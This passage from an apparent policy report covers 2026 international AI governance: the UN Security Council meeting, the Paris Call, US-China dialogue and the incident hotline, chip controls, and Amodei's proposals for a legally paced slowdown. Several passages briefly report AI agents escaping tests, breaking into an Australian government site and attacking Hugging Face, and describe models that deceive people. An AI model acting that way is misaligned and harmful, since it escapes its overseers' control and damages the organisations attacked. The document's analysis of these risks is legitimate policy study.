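A narrower agreement might be quicker. Amodei has suggested starting with prohibitions that every country can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The Biological Weapons Convention already bans states from developing such weapons by any means, but it has no inspectors. A new ban would therefore add most if it required developers to test whether their models can help make these weapons and to let others check the results.

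### The Security Council meeting

On 21 September 2026, the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore, but not yet to create, an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Such an institution would have some of the powers that a limit on ASI would need. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed such appeals that week but wanted practical solutions (*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026).

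Two days later the Security Council held what the Center on International Cooperation describes as its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which held the presidency that month, invited Bengio, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face to speak. Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and secure channels for warning governments of new threats. Australia's prime minister told reporters the same day that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June, according to Chronicle.lu's *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026).

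Governments were much less united than the speakers they had invited. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to write common rules within the UN, with stronger safeguards and supervision, according to Shang and Tan's (2026) report for China's state news agency, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. Russia's delegate wanted each state to decide on its own controls. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said his country would make AI central to its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, and seek a single set of global standards. Kratsios answered that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

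The Security Council could act faster than any treaty conference if its permanent members agreed. In September 2003 President George W. Bush asked it to act against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and seven months later it adopted Resolution 1540. The resolution requires every state to have laws that keep such weapons away from terrorists and other private groups, and it bound all states immediately, without ratification. A similar resolution could require every state to make its frontier developers report serious incidents. But the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto a resolution, and the American and Russian speeches suggest that at least those two would resist. Resolution 1540 also mostly restrained people whom no permanent member wanted to protect, whereas rules on frontier AI would restrain some of the most valuable companies in the United States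 and China.

### The American objection

American opposition to international AI governance is recent. In March 2024 the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which called for safe and trustworthy systems and passed without a vote. The Trump administration reversed course, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 complained that international bodies had promoted burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. According to Chronicle.lu, President Trump has also argued that the United States needs no new AI-specific regulation at home, so his administration is unlikely to accept such rules from abroad.

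Part of this objection is reasonable. A worldwide body in which every state has an equal vote could spend years on definitions, and governments that censor their own citizens would help write its standards. It might also constrain open societies more than closed ones, because journalists and courts make American violations easier to discover. But these are arguments for a small body with a narrow mandate and good inspectors, whereas Kratsios objected to international control in general. The administration does accept some cooperation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions on the Paris Call, and Washington has made a narrow deal with Beijing on AI incidents.

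China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). At the Security Council, its ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke mostly about access. He warned against forming cliques that force countries to take sides, accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony", and promoted open-source models, which anyone can download. It is unclear from these statements whether China would let foreign inspectors into its data centres. China's position is easier to hold while the United States rejects the idea, because China does not have to decide.

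### The Paris Call

On 9 November, seven weeks after the Council meeting, President Macron brought governments and companies together for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) originally listed Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also signed. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Only five of the 20 countries behind the September appeal were on the longer list.

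In the Paris Call, developers promised to include ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. This goes further than European law, since the EU AI Act hardly covers those stages. The developers also promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks.

Other promises are weaker. Developers will support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing practices. Signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which requires little in countries that have none. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, but they only saw value in sharing incident reports and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The published versions also differ on which priorities are urgent. Verification is included in the Dutch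 text and in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), but not in the version on the Canadian prime minister's website.

The signatories set no deadlines or common risk limits. CeSIA, a French AI safety group that helped organise the red lines call, complained that the Paris Call is too weak. That seems fair if the aim is to stop a dangerous project, since a company could keep every promise in the text and still train an ASI. The text has some value as a first step, because two of the leading developers have now publicly accepted that they should be able to switch off an unreleased model.

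### Guterres's deadline and the states without laboratories

Guterres has been sceptical of voluntary restraint. In September, he said "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" pauses would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, he asked UN members to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

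The General Assembly could adopt a political framework within a year by majority vote. Bringing a treaty into force in that time would be faster than any case in this history except the Chernobyl conventions. Guterres did not explicitly ask for a binding text on frontier AI, although he has for autonomous weapons. In 2023 he called for a treaty on those weapons by 2026, and the day after the Barbados summit he was still asking states to start negotiating it. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to hold governments to the new deadline for AI.

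The Barbados summit also showed what countries without frontier laboratories want. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, to give countries a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They also backed an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. These countries could be harmed by a catastrophe they had no part in causing, and Liberia's ambassador warned the Security Council against letting hesitation now lead to one.

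Sharing chips need not undermine a limit on training. A modest regional pool used by many universities and small firms would have far less computing power than a frontier training run needs. It would also be a cheap way to avoid the kind of grievance that has held up the pandemic agreement.

China has offered these countries its own institution. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai, and President Xi Jinping promoted it to Asia-Pacific leaders that November. At that point it was still a proposal, without a charter or members, and it has set no binding limit on frontier AI since. China describes its purpose as sharing the benefits of AI with developing countries and bringing national rules closer together. That responds to the demand for access better than the Paris Call does. But without the United States, the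 organisation could not restrain most of the leading developers, and if only China's partners joined, it would look much like the cliques that Fu warned against.

### Do voluntary steps lead to binding rules?

Supporters of declarations argue that governments accept binding rules more readily once they have tried them voluntarily. From 1989, for example, many governments followed a voluntary procedure for asking importing countries' consent before shipping certain dangerous chemicals, and the Rotterdam Convention of 1998 made it compulsory. In AI, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted non-binding principles in 2019, and both the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe convention later used its definition of an AI system almost word for word. Companies promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and only sixteen months later, in September 2025, California made this a legal duty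 for large frontier developers. The EU's code of practice contains a similar requirement.

However, lawmakers adopted only part of the Seoul promise. Developers must now publish how they would handle a catastrophic risk, but neither California nor the EU has set a level of risk at which developers must stop. Some successful precedents were also slow. The Rotterdam Convention entered into force in 2004, fifteen years after the voluntary procedure began.

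Critics reply that voluntary promises take the place of rules. A government can sign a declaration and claim to have acted, and a company can point to its own commitments when a legislature proposes binding ones. Within weeks of signing the Bletchley Declaration, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of legal duties for frontier developers. In September 2026 President Trump brought together AI executives to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). But the European Parliament kept the legal duties in the AI Act, so voluntary commitments do not always replace binding rules.

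The promises in the declarations became vaguer between Seoul and New Delhi, while the number of signatories roughly tripled, so the declarations did not lead steadily towards binding rules. The firmer texts of autumn 2026 came after AI agents had attacked real organisations, and far fewer states signed them. This suggests that the attacks did more than the summits to change governments' minds. The declarations are also hard to blame for the lack of a treaty, because the United States would probably have rejected one in 2025 and 2026 even without the summits.

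The summits have still done some of the preparation that a treaty would need, mostly on testing and incident reporting. Bengio, Altman, Guterres and the signatories of both autumn declarations all want governments to learn of serious incidents sooner. But governments are no closer to common risk thresholds than they were in 2024, when ministers in Seoul set out to identify them.

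## The talks between the United States and China in 2026

The United States and China, which build nearly all frontier models, signed neither of the autumn declarations, but their leaders discussed AI with each other. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up an incident channel, a direct line between the two governments for warning each other of serious AI incidents. According to the American side, they also agreed that humans should be involved in major military decisions. These agreements do not limit what either country may build.

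Since September the Trump administration has used "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general rather than artificial superintelligence (ASI). An American statement about "SI incidents" therefore also covers the chatbots and agents that people use today.

The two governments have described their agreements differently:

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 14 and 15 May | The leaders discussed "standard guardrails" | The leaders agreed to hold talks between the two governments on AI |
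| Washington, 24 and 25 September | An SI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by" November 2026; a channel for SI incidents | An AI Dialogue with the same purpose, with the next exchange "in" November 2026; a channel for AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Minimum guardrails, which the leaders did not define; humans involved in major military decisions | The countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control |

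### Earlier talks and the Beijing summit

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start talks on AI, as Fudan University recounts, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings calls a mismatch. In Lima in November 2024, the two presidents affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries reached before the new talks. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, mainly because of who had staffed them.

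Trump's visit to Beijing revived the idea of talks on AI. On 19 May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two countries had agreed to hold them, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "standard guardrails", but Gizmodo's *Trump Says He Discussed ‘Standard’ AI Safety Guardrails With Xi* pointed out that no standard guardrails exist. The leaders signed nothing on AI, and the US trade representative said that chip export controls had not come up, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

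Officials then took four months to hold the first talks. By July the United States had chosen Treasury Secretary Bessent to lead its delegation, but the dates, participants and agenda were still undecided, Quartz (2026) reported. Meanwhile, experts from both countries were discussing the dangers of AI at think tanks and universities, in what diplomats call track two talks. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of these meetings.

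### New York and Washington

Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York a few days before Xi's state visit. Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue between the two countries, though it was only the first under Trump.

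In public, Trump seemed to oppose what his Treasury secretary was negotiating. On the morning of 24 September he wrote that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is", that China took the same position, and that the Department of Justice was America's guardrail. A few hours later Xi stood next to him at the White House and said that AI must always remain under human control.

The White House announced the dialogue and the incident channel late on 25 September, and China confirmed them the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts side by side, and they are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. This difference could matter a great deal in a treaty, because negotiators would have to say whether a rule covers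 all AI, frontier models or only ASI.

AI is the seventh of eight items in the Chinese list. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) also says that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum may be as useful as the AI channel in an incident that looks like an attack.

Kratsios immediately set a limit on the new dialogue, writing that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

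### Bessent's agenda and the Shenzhen pledge

Bessent gave the most specific account of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. He also said the talks should prevent misunderstandings, and nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries.

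China's public summary lists none of these topics (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). By 17 November neither government had announced a date for that month's exchange, and it is unclear whether officials held one separately from the leaders' meeting.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told NBC that they both thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails for AI, but that they had not discussed what this meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day, Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

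The military pledge became public a day later, when Bessent described it on CNBC. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He also put it more narrowly, saying that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement. If a general orders an attack and a swarm of drones then picks its own targets, the attack complies with the narrow version but probably not with the broad one.

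The Chinese account of the meeting, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the military pledge. Xi may still have agreed to it, since it fits with what he has said about human control. But without a joint text, it would be hard to hold either government to the pledge. It also requires little change from the United States, because the Pentagon has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" since 2012. The pledge covers far more than the Lima statement two years earlier, which dealt only with nuclear weapons, but it is vaguer and only one side has announced it.

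Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade will probably take up most of their time, because they still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country and decide the future of a tariff truce that expires in January. Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. So Trump and Xi could issue another joint statement on AI or set a date for the next exchange, but they are very unlikely to agree to limit AI development.

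### What the incident channel lacks

The convention on nuclear accidents adopted after Chernobyl shows what a working alert system needs. It defines which accidents a state must report, lists the information to send, such as the accident's time, place and nature, and requires each state to name a contact office. The United States and China have published nothing comparable for AI. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify and what kind of notice each side would give. EconoTimes adds that no public document specifies who would staff the channel or what a government should do after an alert.

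If an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company's network, much as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from American servers and could not tell whether it was an accident. A call from Washington within the hour might prevent retaliation. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, a government could mistake a technical event for an attack. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing share this worry.

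The American government can make the call only if it knows about the escape, so the company must report it quickly. The EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a blog post. California's 2025 law on frontier AI usually gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident to the state, which may be short enough for a regulator but is far too long for a hotline. Neither the United States nor China has promised the other that it will make its companies report sooner.

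A hotline also depends on the Chinese government answering it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart, although the two defence ministries had had a telephone link since 2008. Naming duty officers on both sides would be an easy improvement.

China must also believe the alerts it receives. Both governments test what frontier models can do in offensive cyber operations, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026). A government would not report an attack it had ordered, and it might pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. Sending evidence with an alert, such as records of what the agent did, could make it more credible but could also reveal how the model works. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical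 information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even these.

These gaps look fixable if both sides want to fix them, but fixing them would still leave development without any limit. Through a perfect incident channel, the United States could tell China that an American model had escaped, but the channel would not stop anyone from building the model. With an ASI, a warning after the escape might come too late to help.

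### Why neither side offered more

Both governments rejected American AI executives' September calls for a slowdown, and each suspected that a slowdown would help the other. Trump dismissed fears of human extinction as a "sick conspiracy" meant to give China an advantage. China's foreign ministry responded to an essay by Amodei, saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

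Amodei's other proposals help explain the Chinese reaction. He wanted cooperation with China on the pace of AI, but he also wanted the United States to slow China's progress and keep restricting chip exports. The state-run Global Times called this a Cold War playbook. To the Chinese government, it must have looked like an offer to stop the race while China was behind and keep it behind, and such an offer does little to reduce mutual distrust.

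#### Chips

American chip policy has changed direction more than once in 2026. The government allowed about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy up to 75,000 each of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best. This was a generous allowance. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 75,000 of them perform 3 × 10¹⁹, and would need

10²⁵ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 330,000 seconds,

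or about four days, to reach the training compute at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

But few of the chips arrived, because Chinese customs blocked them. Bessent attributes the lack of orders to China's wish to develop its own chips. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators expect that more American restrictions would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Still, Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's main requests for the September summit.

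On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department instead tightened the controls, including those on chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The timing suggests that the administration did not see the talks as a reason to hold back, and the talks still went ahead. The two governments seem able to keep AI safety separate from the chip dispute as long as they only exchange views. A limit on training would be harder to separate, because they would mainly be negotiating how many chips each side has and where they are.

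McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, sees chip controls as a way to get an agreement rather than an obstacle to one. He expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith on AI safety until pressure on chips changes its calculations, and he recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure. The Baruch Plan suggests this approach may fail, because the United States also negotiated from a strong lead in 1946 and the Soviet Union preferred to catch up. The approach could work if the controls kept China so far behind that it lost hope of catching up, but so far they have not.

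#### Copying

The two governments also disagree about distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer needs only ordinary access to the stronger model and doesn't have to steal its parameters.

In April 2026 the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The Next Web reported that in September three American security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. China replied that the United States was trying to suppress Chinese companies to build a monopoly. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique. Many developers use it, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

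How much China depends on distillation matters for an agreement. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, a pause by American companies alone would also slow their Chinese rivals, who would have no better models to learn from. Such a pause would then be less risky for the United States than Trump suggests. If the other two are right, China could overtake the United States during the pause.

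#### A narrow gap

Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, close to Finke's estimate that China is seven months behind overall. The true gap is probably larger, because American laboratories have stronger models they have not released.

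The gap in chips is much wider than the gap in models. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are many years behind. Evidently, a large lead in hardware has not yet given the United States a large lead in models.

A small gap makes an agreement easier in one way and harder in another. China would give up less by stopping now than it would have two years ago, which makes an equal limit easier to accept. But the United States could lose its lead by pausing alone for half a year, and China can reasonably hope to get ahead by continuing. With the two so close, much depends on whether each government fears defeat more than catastrophe, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues.

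### Does China fear losing control of AI?

Evidence is growing that parts of the Chinese leadership take the danger seriously. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk yet from such an authoritative outlet.

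Xi spoke of human control in Washington and Shenzhen. Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to the United States, told a defence conference in Beijing in September that the two countries had a growing need to cooperate on AI.

A sceptic can explain most of this as diplomacy, since a government can warn about AI without giving anything up. Roytburg observes that talk of human control lets Beijing present itself as the responsible power while Trump rejects guardrails. China is also building a coalition. In July it launched its World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

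The *Qiushi* essay saying that AI might end humanity is harder to dismiss, because the journal's main readers are party officials, and the party would have little reason to tell them this if it only wanted to impress foreigners. But an essay in a party journal is not a policy, and the same leadership wants Chinese AI used throughout the economy. Most likely, Chinese leaders think the risk is real but have not decided what they would give up to reduce it.

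Chinese fear alone would not prevent a race, because a single sceptical government can start one, and the US government is currently the more openly sceptical of the two. Trump calls the dangers a conspiracy, but his public statements may not reflect everything his administration believes, since Bessent has spent months negotiating a system to warn of them.

### A first step, or talk that leaves the race intact?

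Most analysts who welcome the talks expect little from them at first. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, said before the Washington summit that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but that the leaders only needed to create political space by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. By this standard, the leaders have succeeded. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough in Washington but valued the new working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating.

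Others doubt that the talks will affect the race. Sarah Kreps told ABC News after the summit that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of global competition, which makes it very difficult to "take aggressive action together" (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026)). The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), written after the Beijing summit, says that strategic competition remains unchanged and predicts that future meetings will manage tensions rather than resolve them.

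The history of the Cold War hotline gives some support to both views. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on it in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and signed the test ban less than seven weeks later. But they had already been negotiating the ban for years, and the crisis probably prompted both agreements, rather than the hotline leading to the ban. In 1971 the two countries agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents. They first limited their missiles in 1972, nine years after the hotline, and built thousands of warheads in the meantime. A hotline can therefore be the first of several steps, but it does not make the later ones come quickly.

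The AI talks have not been especially fast either. The United States and China agreed on an incident channel 19 weeks after the Beijing summit. The Chernobyl notification convention was in force 14 weeks after talks began, even though it was far more detailed and involved many more countries. Counting from the San Francisco meeting in 2023, the two countries took almost three years to agree that they should warn each other, and they have not specified what the warnings should cover.

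The next steps could still come fairly soon if they are as undemanding as the earlier ones. Within a few months, officials could define a serious incident, name contacts and test the line, and exchanging testing methods would not require much more. None of these steps needs a treaty or Senate approval. But their pace is a poor guide to how soon the two governments could agree to limit training. They moved this quickly by leaving out everything such a limit would require: a definition of the technology, a numerical threshold, inspections and a settlement over chips.

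The best reason for optimism is that Trump and Xi meet so often. If they meet in Miami, they will have met four times in eight months, and at any of these meetings they could tell their officials to draft a limit if both wanted one. But an arrangement that depends on the two leaders may end when one of them leaves office. The Geneva talks ended when Biden left, and Trump's term ends in January 2029. If talks on a limit began in January 2027 and went at the pace of the test ban, the agreement would take effect almost three years after Trump left office.

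## Proposals for a temporary or conditional slowdown

While the two governments discussed how to warn each other of accidents, many people who build frontier models asked for ways to slow AI development. Their proposals would slow it for a set time, or only once a warning sign appears. Few of them want a permanent ban. Most of the proposals start with American law and would address China later.

On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people soon signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI backed the statement as a company. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*,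 argues that without such groundwork, companies and governments will later be unable to coordinate, or will have to use much worse methods.

A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. Scientific American quoted the objection that Elon Musk would never slow down, let alone China, and noted that Anthropic had filed to go public days before its call. Musk did respond favourably when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a slowdown in September, but it is easy to praise a slowdown before anyone has to carry it out.

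### Amodei's plan

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he once saw little point in a slowdown, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones and nobody would have known how to use the extra time. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these failures directly, and Amodei thinks another year or two to do so could greatly reduce the risk. He changed his mind because of the speed at which AI now helps to build AI and because of the Hugging Face attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's hardware and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

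The September essay proposes three steps. Each company would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law.

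Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, turns this into an outline for an American law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the five parts:

1. A company assesses the risks each time it starts to train a frontier model or begins to use one internally. It also discloses serious incidents, and shares the sensitive details with regulators or independent evaluators.
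2. Government agencies, or testers they license, check each model for dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block a release, internal use or further training if the risk is unacceptable, but it must follow a defined procedure so that officials cannot decide arbitrarily or in secret.
3. Evaluators work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
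4. After a company trains a much more capable model, it waits before using that model to improve later ones.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The wait would last 60 to 90 days, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). It would probably slow a company by less than that, because researchers could go on working with older models. If Anthropic has doubled its pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as METR tentatively estimates, then without that help the company would work at 1.2 times its old pace. In 90 days it would then make as much progress as it now makes in

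90 × 1.2 ÷ 2 = 54 days,

so the wait would cost it at most 36 days. If AI help instead made research five times as fast, the same wait could cost 68 days. The rule therefore slows companies most when they are closest to recursive self-improvement, which is when Amodei thinks a slowdown matters most.

However, the law would have to define "much more capable". A company could train a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, and never have to wait. The fifth part also needs a definition and a permitted rate of progress, and Congress would probably struggle to set that rate while experts still disagree about how to measure capability.

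The plan makes no direct demands of Chinese companies. Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety, and he welcomed the new incident channel. But he would block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad, guard model weights against theft and crack down on distillation. These measures are meant to hold China back while American companies slow down, which gives Beijing little reason to join.

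### Who backs it, and the charge of regulatory capture

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of the September essay. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on 30 November. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want shared limits on how intelligent an AI may become relative to people. Under their proposal, companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each successive threshold, so the slowdown would also be conditional, but on proof of safety rather than a sign of danger.

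David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, often to keep smaller rivals out. In September he had told the companies to slow down voluntarily if they were worried, and said that liability for harmful products, rather than a system of government approval, should discipline them (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also told CBS News that fear of AI is "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

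Sacks's most specific complaint is about a bill drafted by Anthropic that was circulating in Congress in October. It would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as a frontier model, and Sacks expects this to cover most of Silicon Valley eventually (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). His concern is reasonable, because a company with 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would pass that threshold in 29 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the training run would cost about $14 million, which many start-ups can afford. But the bill could easily be narrowed. California's law, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have revenues above $500 million a year.

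The rest of the plan looks less like regulatory capture. The wait would mainly delay whichever company has just built the strongest model, which would help its rivals catch up. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and says that obeying the new law should not protect a company from being sued. Companies that write rules for their own benefit usually ask for the opposite. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with Amodei on both points. Amodei replies to Sacks that liability should add to regulation rather than replace it, which seems right because no court could collect damages after an existential catastrophe.

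Another objection is that Amodei is the wrong person to lead a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and was preparing to sell its shares by promising investors an enormous market. This is a good reason for Congress to write the law without relying on Anthropic's draft, but not to reject outside testing, which would take decisions away from Anthropic too.

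### How competition acts on a single company

Anthropic's experience with voluntary commitments shows why Amodei wants a law. In 2023 the company committed to pausing training whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that such commitments no longer made sense when competitors were pressing ahead.

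In November, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories said Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including safety researchers, the psychologist Steven Pinker and some people who want AI to advance faster.

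Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. That is between a sixth and a quarter of the wait he recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and the AI race. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

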